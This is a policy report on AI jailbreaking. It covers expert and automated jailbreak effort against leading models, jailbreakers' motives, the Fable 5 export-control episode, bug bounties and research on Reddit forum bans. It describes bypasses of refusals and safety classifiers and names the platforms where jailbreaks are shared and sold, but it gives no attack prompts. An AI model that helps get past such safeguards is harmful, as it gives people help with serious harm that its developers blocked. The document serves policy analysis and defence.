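The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with AI companies to test their models' safeguards. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request to the same model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. Experts found a universal jailbreak for dangerous biology requests in 10 minutes on the earlier model, because a publicly known weakness was enough. On the later model, they needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

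A roughly 40-fold increase in six months is impressive, but I would not assume that AI in general is getting safer at that rate.

The 40-fold increase rests on two models, and AISI's report doesn't identify them or say whether one company made both. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the increase is "between model generations". But *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a leader of AISI's testing team, says the time needed to jailbreak the latest models from different companies ranges from about 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the 40-fold increase could therefore reflect which two models AISI compared.

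Protection also varies widely by subject. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break for biology and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies had put most of their effort into biology, and the improvement came from that effort rather than from more intelligent models. In data from a public contest, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

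The 2026 results mostly concern hacking, so they don't extend the biology series directly.

| Model and subject | Expert effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Earlier leading model, biology | 10 minutes |
| Leading model six months later, biology | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, hacking (April 2026) | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, hacking (mid-2026) | Often "within hours", in every round |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from the model's system card, the safety document OpenAI published with it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for what was then the newest ChatGPT. OpenAI changed its safeguards afterwards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the testers help that no outsider would have, including the exact wording of its policies and immediate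 feedback on what its filters had flagged. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the testers reported, and AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met the criteria for a serious one, according to OpenAI's Astra system card. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and the company added protections against them. A high score on a fixed set of jailbreaks is good evidence that copying old ones will fail, but weaker evidence that an expert will fail to find a new one.

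AISI's experience suggests that there is an arms race, contrary to Creo and colleagues' conclusion. Davies says that each time defenders made progress over two years, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. He expects attacks to keep getting more complex wherever dedicated people attempt them. Both accounts can be true because AISI's testers are dedicated attackers, while most WildChat users were not.

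### Casual users and experts

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much a low-effort attacker would spend to jailbreak four leading models. Its program, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), automatically combined known kinds of jailbreak and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding a universal attack that worked in every subject cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

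GPT-5.6 resisted a large automated search based on known methods, but AISI's experts broke it in every round, often within hours. The comparison is not exact, since AISI had inside information and OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks AISI had reported before launch. Still, it is probably the clearest illustration that patching can make a model very hard to break for someone relying on public material without making it secure against a skilled person who keeps trying. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did, but it has not measured this.

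But casual users don't have to find jailbreaks themselves. If one expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and posts it to a forum with 229,000 members, as r/ChatGPTJailbreak had when it closed, that is about a tenth of a second of work per member. Increasing the expert's effort 40-fold barely affects the other members as long as the expert shares the jailbreak and it keeps working. Casual users' access depends mostly on how quickly the developer finds and blocks a shared jailbreak. Fast patching makes public sharing less worthwhile and gives experts more reason to keep their discoveries private.

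Patching one model may also send people to another, which would be displacement rather than defiance. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several more, and the gap between $58 and $14,000 shows how much easier the next one might be. FAR.AI did not follow any real attackers, so its figures can't show how many switch and how many give up.

Newer safeguards also make patching harder to separate from punishment. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, so a persistent jailbreaker may face tighter restrictions than a first-time user. If persistent jailbreakers later succeed less often or stop trying, it will be difficult to tell whether the model became harder to break or the account restrictions discouraged them.

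The expert times are also a limited guide to how communities behave, because AISI pays its testers to keep going. The times show that a skilled person can still break a patched model in a working day, but whether an unpaid hobbyist would spend that long depends on what they get out of jailbreaking.

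## What jailbreakers say, and how they reacted to bans

Researchers have asked prolific jailbreakers and ordinary chatbot users why they jailbreak, but these studies don't cover reactions to enforcement. The evidence on reactions comes mostly from a few public cases, especially from one pseudonymous jailbreaker.

### Why people do it

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They first approached the most active participants in online discussions, then asked each one to suggest others. The group included Google and Microsoft employees, a game designer, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm.

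The researchers avoid exact counts on principle, using "most" for more than half of the 28 interviewees, "many" for seven to 13 and "some" for four to six. Most took part for fun, mainly in their own time. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Many mentioned curiosity, or worry about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly. Many also valued the attention they got for a good post, though the interviewers had explicitly asked about outside rewards. Some did the work professionally, and one hoped to be hired to do it. Another wanted the public to see that OpenAI's safeguards would fail against a clever opponent.

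None of the interviewees expressed any wish to do harm, but this is weak evidence about jailbreakers in general. Inie and colleagues studied people who share their results openly, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes. The interviews also took place before there was much enforcement to react to. Only one participant had received negative feedback for posting jailbreaks, and only once.

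*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with people who study red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws. A common reason for entering the field was seeing users get around safeguards and share the conversations online. One team collected forum discussions as data. If a crackdown drove those discussions into private channels, such researchers would lose some of their data.

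Ordinary users are much less committed, but there are far more of them. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024 and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. About 28% had tried to get an answer the chatbot had refused to give, half of them more than once. Among the 351 who remembered a refusal, about two thirds had tried to get around it.

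Of these respondents, 129 were exploring the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. Many gave more than one reason. The questionnaire offered only these three motives, so it could not show how many people acted to make money, gain status or cause harm. Its definition of jailbreaking was also very broad. One respondent was writing a book and wanted a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would often be a better description.

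### Which motives a penalty should affect

Applied to the motives that jailbreakers report, and to two that they have reason to hide, Becker's account suggests the following.

| Motive | What deterrence theory expects |
|---|---|
| Curiosity or fun | Casual users stop at a small cost, because other amusements are available. Enthusiasts may not |
| Information or a finished task | People stop if they can get it elsewhere, and otherwise try another model |
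| Status | Losing an account costs little if followers admire the person for it. Losing the audience costs more |
| Principle | Small penalties do little, since giving in would itself be a loss |
| Money | People stop if the expected penalty exceeds the income, or if legal work pays better |
| Harm | People stop only if they expect to be identified, and otherwise hide |

Bans seem unlikely to stop the most dangerous users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them plan attacks and design explosives, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. Neither group is likely to volunteer for an interview or care much about losing a chatbot account, and a penalty severe enough to deter a curious student might not affect them.

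Making models harder to break may discourage hobbyists even if no one is punished. Most of the non-professionals Inie and colleagues interviewed estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on a problem, so they could give up on a model that takes an expert seven hours to break. But several also enjoyed the contest, and a harder model might appeal to them more.

### Pliny the Liberator

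The best documented jailbreaker posts as Pliny the Liberator, formerly Pliny the Prompter, and founded a large Discord community for jailbreaking. In a 2024 interview with VentureBeat, Pliny gave a clear statement of reactance, saying that being forbidden to do something was "a surefire way to light a fire in my belly". Pliny's other stated motives were enjoyment of beating well-funded research teams, a belief that safeguards were mostly futile, and a wish for people to know what the models could really do.

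The statement is also about prohibition in general. At the time, Pliny had received warnings from AI companies but no bans, and said that companies had been impressed by the work. Pliny thought some concern about legal risk was wise but found it hard to know what to worry about without clear laws on jailbreaking. A person who gets both warnings and compliments from the same industry has little reason to expect a serious penalty, so Pliny's persistence in 2024 is very weak evidence of how they would have responded to one.

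On 29 May 2024 Pliny released a custom version of ChatGPT on OpenAI's own site, with a jailbreak built in for anybody to use. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024) reports that OpenAI removed it within hours, after it had spread on X and the news site Futurism had covered it. The publicity came before the removal and probably prompted it, which is the reverse of the Streisand effect. The custom chatbot ran only on OpenAI's servers, so people could no longer use it, although Pliny's screenshots stayed online.

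Pliny lost an account to a ban in 2025, later got it back, and by June 2026 was again publishing attacks on new models. Pliny had already been breaking new models within hours of release before the ban, so carrying on afterwards shows that the ban failed to deter, but is too little evidence to call defiance. The penalty was also small, because the company reversed it.

Pliny also has a financial reason to stay visible. Asked in 2024 about making money from jailbreaking, Pliny mentioned contract work that included some red teaming. A famous jailbreak advertises a tester's skill, and a ban that makes the news might too. A company can pay jailbreakers to look for flaws it wants to fix, but Pliny kept publishing jailbreaks after starting such work.

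In 2026, some less prominent users who said they had been banned urged others to run models on their own computers, where no company can ban them. The bans and the reasons given for them are self-reported. Recommending a local model is also much easier than switching to one. If many did switch, that would be displacement, and possibly the gateway effect that Hobbs and Roberts found after China blocked Instagram.

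### The rise and fall of Fable 5

The most dramatic enforcement action so far was against a developer. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that had fewer safeguards and was meant for a small group of trusted partners. Separate AI filters called classifiers checked Fable 5's conversations for dangerous requests. Anthropic had deliberately made them so strict that they would block more harmless requests than in any earlier launch. According to CyberScoop, the company said that 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak.

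Shortly after the launch, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots covering cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what were supposedly the model's internal instructions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak, saying that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic said Pliny had got the model to continue after it declined, but had not defeated the classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

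Part of the dispute is over what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic was using the word for something that gets past the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with serious harm. Under the broader and more common definition, talking a model out of a refusal counts even if the answer is easy to find elsewhere. Companies have an interest in the narrow definition, and jailbreakers have an interest in the broad one. But the narrow one is more relevant to whether Pliny's post made anybody more dangerous, which the screenshots did little to settle.

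A separate report, from Amazon, led to the order. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share a report on how its researchers had bypassed the safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, but was given no details of the threat.

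The letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the Anthropic statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Its ban on foreign nationals also applied to Anthropic employees. Willison set a script to query Fable 5, which had been public for three days, about once a minute. The script lost access at 9:59 p.m.

0DIN (2026), an AI security group, blames Pliny's viral post for bringing Fable 5 to the government's attention. Anthropic and Axios both point instead to a confidential report from Amazon, and their account is more convincing because it includes the calls and their timing. Pliny's post could have made officials more receptive, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The difference matters because only 0DIN's account makes the order look like a consequence of public jailbreaking.

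### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's case on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that any bypass exposing a cyberweapon is serious, and noted that Anthropic had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon. He said the government had acted reluctantly and would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the flaw.

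Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing special. It later found in tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos. That would justify close attention to Mythos, but it doesn't address the objection that the reported bypass gave people abilities they could already get elsewhere.

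Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She says Anthropic did not pay her. In passages quoted by Willison, she argued that the researchers had asked for the kind of repair work defenders do every day, and that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. In a post on her company's site, Moussouris urged the government to lift the controls and described an open letter to the commerce secretary. Dozens of security experts signed the letter, according to CyberScoop.

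The technical evidence mostly favours Anthropic and Moussouris. Sacks's account of the negotiations is harder to assess, because the two sides disagree about what the government asked for and how much it explained. There may also have been reasons that neither side discussed openly. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether hostility to the company had played a part. Sacks denied that earlier disputes were a factor.

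The government let a group of US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, with a classifier trained to block the reported technique. In July, Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while bugs accumulate. Anthropic had already acknowledged extra false alarms.

If the order deterred anyone, it was probably AI companies. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that it amounted to a licensing regime and that companies would not dare to cross the White House. Within 18 days, Anthropic had built a new filter, begun drafting a severity scale with other companies, planned round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports and promised the government expanded early access to some future models. Some of these commitments extended work already under way, so they can't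 all be attributed to the order.

The government punished neither Amazon nor Pliny, and it did not need a rare flaw to act. 0DIN says it had found 11 working jailbreaks in Fable 5 when the shutdown cut its testing short, compared with 91 in the earlier Opus 4.8 and 130 in Opus 4.7. Fable 5 seems to have been unusually hard to break, though the shortened test makes the counts hard to compare. Since 0DIN found jailbreaks in all three models, a government willing to suspend a model over one narrow jailbreak could probably find a reason to suspend almost any model.

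### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

On 24 July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but declined to publish it, citing fear that more models would be banned. It is unclear whether the jailbreak worked, or whether Pliny later released it or reported it to a developer.

Taken at face value, this is surprising, because two years earlier Pliny had described prohibition as a spur, and the public releases had continued despite warnings and an account ban. The suspension of a model apparently stopped them, even though it was aimed at somebody else.

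Whether this was deterrence depends on who has to bear the penalty. Another Fable-style order would mainly harm the developer and its customers, who include Pliny. In 2024 Pliny reported using ChatGPT or Claude in nearly every part of their online life, so losing a leading model would harm Pliny personally too.

Becker's formula can accommodate concern for other people with one more term. For someone neutral about risk, publishing is worthwhile if

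Y > p × (f + aL)

where Y is the gain from publishing, p the chance that the government suspends the model, f the publisher's own loss, L the total loss to everybody else, and a the weight the publisher gives to other people's losses. Suppose a suspension would cost 100 million users $1 each, and the publisher cares about a stranger's dollar only one ten-thousandth as much as their own. Other people's losses would still weigh as much as a $10,000 fine. The numbers are invented, but they show how an order against a popular model could restrain a person who would shrug off an account ban.

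The same term explains why suspending models over jailbreaks would be a terrible way to deter anyone malicious. For someone indifferent to other users, a is zero. For someone who wants to hurt the developer, a is negative, and the policy gives them another reason to publish. A competitor could exploit the policy too.

Pliny's explanation may also be incomplete. Announcing a jailbreak without publishing it attracts attention but prevents others from checking the claim, which could have appealed to Pliny after Anthropic publicly disputed the previous one. Keeping it private also prevents the developer from patching it. Pliny may have been sincere, but we can't tell from one unverified statement whether the reason was fear of a ban or these other motives.

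Even if the fear was genuine, the benefit to safety is uncertain. Withholding a jailbreak from the public keeps it from thousands of casual users, but if the developer isn't told either, the flaw stays open for whoever finds it next. If Amazon's private report caused the June order, staying off social media offers only partial protection, because a confidential warning to the government could get a model taken down just as a viral post might. A researcher who concluded this might decide not to report a jailbreak to anyone.

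### Paying people to report

Companies can try to make reporting a jailbreak more attractive than posting it. A bug bounty pays people for flaws they report privately. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith. Some disclosure channels pay nothing but let the finder publish after the company has had time to respond.

These measures should appeal to people who can get what they want from them. Testers who want money get paid, and those who enjoy the puzzle can still solve it. People who want recognition need to be able to talk about what they found, and the existing programmes serve them badly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that participants must be accepted first and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's non-disclosure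 terms cover even flaws it has already fixed. The companies also judge severity by criteria that participants can't see.

Anyone outside those programmes has few options. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google considers such programmes the wrong way to handle jailbreaks, which take long-term work to fix, and relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Companies' safe harbour promises to security researchers may not cover jailbreaks either.

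The Fable 5 episode did produce one better reporting channel. Anthropic now accepts reports of hacking-related jailbreaks for the model from anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement, though it doesn't pay for them. Researchers may tell other affected companies and can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical weapons is closed, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. If they are right, the order against Anthropic, which was prompted by a jailbreak, made jailbreaks easier to report.

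Evidence on how many jailbreakers take part in company-run testing is poor. People do attack models when companies invite them to. Willison describes a two-month exercise that Anthropic hosted to test an earlier set of classifiers, part of research that involved thousands of hours of red teaming. But this doesn't show how many participants would otherwise have posted jailbreaks publicly. Users of the technology forum Hacker News mostly criticized OpenAI's bounty for biology jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, and one who was interested in the subject balked at the non-disclosure agreement. Their comments show that some people dislike the terms, but not how many people applied or how many reports they submitted.

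Treating researchers badly may provoke public disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn about companies that make legal threats or break commitments, citing an independent researcher who recently published six vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. The case resembles the defiance Sherman described, but it involves one researcher and ordinary software, so it can't show how often jailbreakers would do the same.

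A bounty can reduce public jailbreaks even if it attracts more attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people find 100 jailbreaks a year without a bounty and post 60 of them. If a bounty raises the number found to 150 but only 30 reach the public, public jailbreaks halve and the company learns of many more flaws. But rewarding attackers has risks. People who would never have looked for a jailbreak may start, and someone who finds a serious flaw may threaten to publish it to get more money. The company also gains very little if finders report a few trivial flaws for money and keep posting the good ones.

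Anthropic has argued the opposite, that a malicious person who finds a jailbreak might sell it on the black market if there is no well-paid way to report it. A bounty competes with such sales only if it pays enough, and it won't attract someone who wants to use the jailbreak themselves. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that, as far as they knew, no government or private contractor had tried to buy any jailbreaks. One person's experience two years ago is weak evidence about the market for jailbreaks of today's far more capable models.

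Since 1988, an independent coordination centre has taken reports of software security flaws, passed them to the affected companies and helped to agree when the finder may publish. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from several US universities released in July 2026, sends reports about AI models into the same process, though its success depends on whether AI companies respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for jailbreaks that would also publish how many reports it receives, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long companies take to fix them. Comparing those figures with the number of jailbreaks posted publicly would show whether reporting was replacing publication or adding to it.

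## What happens after a forum is banned

A forum ban closes a meeting place to all its members, unlike an account ban, which stops one jailbreaker at a time. The main example in AI is Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025, but there is little evidence about what its members did next. Researchers have learned much more from earlier Reddit bans, mostly of hate forums, which differ from jailbreak forums in important ways.

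### The end of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

PiunikaWeb reported the ban within hours. Visitors found a notice that the forum had violated Rule 8, which usually covers interfering with the normal use of Reddit. The notice didn't explain what the interference was. Some users speculated that jailbreak prompts might disrupt Reddit's data-sharing deals with companies like OpenAI. An X user cited by PiunikaWeb said Reddit gave the community no warning.

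The ban angered some people. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an opinion piece on a technology blog, called it a power move meant to discourage resistance and objected that Reddit had identified no specific harm. An unexplained ban after years of tolerance could easily look unfair, which is one of Sherman's conditions for defiance, but a blog post is only evidence of annoyance. The article also states that jailbreaking "simply moved elsewhere", but gives no data on where it went or how much survived.

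X tightened its rules at about the same time. PiunikaWeb, which credits Pliny with noticing the change, reported that the terms taking effect on 15 January 2026 forbid "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" intended to override safety controls. Users who break the rule could lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb said the big platforms appeared to be coordinating, but also linked X's new terms to an unrelated dispute with a startup over the Twitter trademark. The timing makes the Reddit ban harder to study, because any rise or fall in jailbreak posts on X in early 2026 could have been caused by the new terms, people arriving from Reddit, or both.

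### Where the members went

On 20 December 2025, somebody registered the banned forum's name as a web domain. The site runs on Lemmy, free software for building Reddit-style forums, and its stated operator is the "ChatGPTJailbreak Community". URLert, a website security checker, describes the site's traffic as low and lists it at 1,829,301 in Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity.

A site that had kept most of the old forum's 229,000 members as regular visitors would probably rank much higher. But the rank is only a rough guide, because Lemmy sites can exchange posts and some people may read the forum through a different site. Members who never visited the successor may also have gone somewhere else rather than given up.

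PiunikaWeb wrote that Discord servers were filling up with displaced Reddit users and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralized platforms, a category that includes Lemmy. It gave no member counts, and because it was published on the day of the ban, it couldn't show who stayed. Many members may not have needed to move because they already used Discord. Pillar Security's *Top 5 AI Jailbreaking Communities to Follow*, written while the Reddit forum was still open, recommended both the forum and a Discord server. It is also unclear how many people continued on Reddit, in replacement forums or general AI forums.

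Measuring how much activity the ban displaced requires knowing how active the old forum was, not just how many members its successor has. The figure of 229,000 counts people who had joined, some of whom may not have visited for years. In eight forums that Reddit banned between 2015 and 2018, people who had posted or commented at least ten times in the previous year made up between 3% and 17% of subscribers (Thomas, Riehm and colleagues, 2021, *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events*).

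If r/ChatGPTJailbreak was in that range, it had between 7,000 and 38,000 active members. Successor forums with a combined 5,000 regulars would have kept between 13% and 71% of that active membership. One could call the ban a success if the share was near 13%, but if it was near 71%, the ban mostly moved the community elsewhere.

Reddit removes a banned forum's past posts, so outsiders can measure its former activity only if somebody archived those posts. Even a complete archive would not include readers who copied prompts without posting.

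### Four platforms with different roles

By 2026 jailbreakers were using several platforms for different purposes. Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a company that tracks threats across social platforms, said in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and develop them together on Discord. Sellers use the messaging app Telegram. Jailbreakers use X for promotion and often link from there to the places where people do the work, though Aliapoulios called this last point "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

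In 2023, two years before the Reddit ban, Shen and colleagues had already found jailbreaks on Discord, Reddit and prompt-sharing websites. Aliapoulios says that jailbreaking was once a niche interest and has since spread across platforms, but the ban may not have caused that spread. Growing demand could have produced the same specialization, since sellers want private messages and payments while beginners want something easy to search.

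Reddit's absence from the list is weak evidence too. Open Measures focuses on "fringe communities on fringe platforms", so it might have paid little attention to Reddit even if the forum had stayed open. To show that the ban caused the spread, one would need evidence that activity on the other platforms grew faster in December 2025 than before.

IT Brew's article appeared after X's new terms took effect, and it still presents X as an important place to advertise jailbreaks, so the terms had not obviously driven jailbreakers away. A rule that a platform rarely enforces would probably deter few people, and there is no good public evidence of how often X has enforced this one.

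### The bans of 2015

In June 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with over 150,000 subscribers that mocked overweight people. It banned a smaller racist forum that August. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues followed 22,211 people who had posted in the first forum and 3,347 in the second (*You Can't Stay Here*, 2017). They matched each person with someone who had not posted in the banned forums but used other forums popular with their members. The matched accounts were also similar in age, number of posts and score from other users' votes.

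After the ban, 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%. The remaining users posted about as often as their matches did. The researchers also compiled lists of hateful words typical of the two forums. Relative to the comparison groups, use of these words fell by 91% among r/fatpeoplehate's users and by 81% among the racist forum's.

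Members moved to other parts of Reddit. The researchers found 1,201 forums where former r/fatpeoplehate users at least doubled their posting, and 275 where former users of the racist forum did. Hateful language did not rise significantly in these forums among either newcomers or existing users. Users immediately created copies with names like r/fatpeoplehate2, but within weeks Reddit had banned them or they had died out. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (Saleem and Ruths, 2018) also found that r/fatpeoplehate's users commented less after the ban and that more of them stopped entirely.

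The bans may also have deterred other forums, which would be a diffusion of benefits. Chandrasekharan and colleagues heard that some forums tried not to attract the attention of Reddit's administrators for fear of being banned next, but this evidence was only anecdotal.

The large fall in hateful words partly reflects how the earlier study counted them. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, object that it included posts from the banned forums. Members had used the words most heavily there, so closing the forums would cut the total even if nobody behaved differently anywhere else. The result still shows that members did not move most of their hateful posting to other parts of Reddit, but it is much weaker evidence that the ban changed how they talked.

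Some users of the banned forums carried on outside Reddit. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on the rival site Voat, where a forum of the same name continued to mock overweight people. They concluded that the ban had worked for Reddit but had probably not made the internet less hateful overall.

### Two communities that moved together

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed banned communities to their new sites. They found large falls in daily posts and users after r/The_Donald and r/Incels left Reddit. (Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", are men who blame their looks, and often women, for their lack of sexual relationships.) Newcomers also arrived more slowly. In the Trump community, their rate of arrival fell about 30% from its earlier average.

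Both communities had time to prepare. Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald in June 2019, hiding it from search results, and the moderators built a backup site and advertised it at the top of the forum for months. r/Incels had only two weeks between its quarantine and its ban in November 2017, but its leaders had already discussed leaving, and its members organized the move on Discord. If r/ChatGPTJailbreak really received no warning, its members had less chance to move as a group and would be more likely to scatter, which would make them harder to count.

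The estimated drops are changes at the moment of the move. The totals for the 120 days before and after it give a different impression, especially for incels.

| | Posts before | Posts after | People posting before | People posting after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 80,002 | 38,510 |
| Incels | 358,000 | 411,000 | 18,088 | 2,270 |

The incels' new site had an eighth as many people posting as the Reddit forum, yet they produced 15% more posts. The estimated 73% drop in daily posts doesn't mean the community stayed that quiet, because a small number of committed members had brought the volume back within four months. This doesn't contradict Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who measured the drop against a forum that was growing quickly and might have become much larger on Reddit. The records also have gaps on some days.

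The departure of casual members does not fully explain the change in tone on the Trump site. Among people who used the same name on both sites, the share of posts that software rated as highly toxic rose by about a third, although this figure covers only those who had written at least one such post on each site. The corresponding increase among incels was not statistically significant.

Resentment could explain why the Trump supporters became more abusive, but so could the loss of Reddit's moderators, who would have removed some of those posts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues favour the second explanation. If they are right, the ban allowed people to post more abuse rather than making them angrier, and the increase would not count as defiance. They also suggest that platforms planning to ban a community should do so early, because a smaller forum will produce a smaller successor.

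Their figures leave out members who moved elsewhere. After the r/Incels ban, another Reddit forum, r/Braincels, reportedly became popular until Reddit banned it too.

### The mass ban of 2020

In June 2020, Reddit banned many forums under a new rule against hateful content but did not suspend their users. Di Lizia and Shevchenko identified 112 of the larger banned forums and about 189,000 people who had commented in them between January and March. They examined nearly all of that year's Reddit comments outside the banned forums. They compared these users with people who used other parts of Reddit and with people who used forums of similar size that stayed open.

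After the ban, a core group, the quarter of users who had made the largest share of their comments in banned forums, commented about 5% more on the rest of Reddit (the paper's introduction says 10%). The increase came from users of left-wing forums, with no change among right-wing users. Some of the extra comments were in forums the group already used, and they also tried new ones for a few weeks.

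Users of the banned forums also used about 20% fewer slurs per comment. Most of the decrease remained when the researchers compared people commenting in the same discussion, so neither stricter moderators nor a move to politer forums can explain much of it. The decline took about ten weeks to level off. Di Lizia and Shevchenko think people had been picking up habits of speech in the banned forums and using them elsewhere, then gradually lost them after the ban. Their list of slurs would miss newly invented ones, although members would have had trouble agreeing on new words after such a sudden ban.

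A 20% fall is far smaller than the 81% to 91% found after the 2015 bans. The bans and word lists differ, but much of the gap is probably because the 20% figure leaves out the banned forums. When a company reports how much forbidden material disappeared from its site after a ban, the drop comes mostly from deleting the forum where people posted it.

The researchers checked whether the communities had regrouped by measuring how often former members replied to one another. These replies rose sharply for a week, probably because people were discussing the ban, and then returned to their earlier trend. This is good evidence that the groups did not regroup on Reddit, but the study did not follow users to other sites. Di Lizia and Shevchenko name only r/GenderCritical as having moved elsewhere. They overlook r/The_Donald, whose members had already moved when Reddit formally banned it that same month.

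Researchers disagree about how many people a ban drives off Reddit altogether.

| Study | Banned forums' users who left | Comparison users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues, r/fatpeoplehate | 21% | 10% |
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues, racist forum | 19% | 16% |
| Thomas and colleagues, eight bans | Almost always under 10% | Fewer, for most bans |
| Cima and colleagues, 15 forums in 2020 | 16% | 2% |
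| Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 112 forums in 2020 | No visible difference | No visible difference |

A likely reason is that the studies covered different people. Cima and colleagues followed regular commenters, whereas Di Lizia and Shevchenko counted anyone who had commented at least once in three months, most of whom had little reason to leave. Thomas and colleagues found that people who had posted more in a banned forum were more likely to leave. They also used a longer record than the study of the 2015 bans, so someone who took a break and came back would no longer count as having left. An abandoned account also doesn't always mean that the person has left, since opening a new one takes a minute.

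The 2020 ban also produced the best evidence that a minority of users respond with defiance. Cima and colleagues found that average toxicity fell by 4.1% among users who stayed on Reddit, but about 5% of users became much more toxic. A companion paper, *The Great Ban* (2024), calls these users "resentful" and shows that their share varied by forum. Users of some forums, such as r/soyboys, barely changed, while in others most users whose behavior changed substantially became more toxic. The users who left Reddit had been the most toxic before the ban.

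Some people become more abusive over any period of several months, so the 5% overstates defiance unless the ban caused every increase. The resentful users also had limited influence. Only 16% of users became both more toxic and more active, and 21% of those who became more toxic received approval from other users. But a small minority matters more when one person can do serious harm alone, which is a larger concern with jailbreaks than with insults.

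### Hate forums and jailbreak forums

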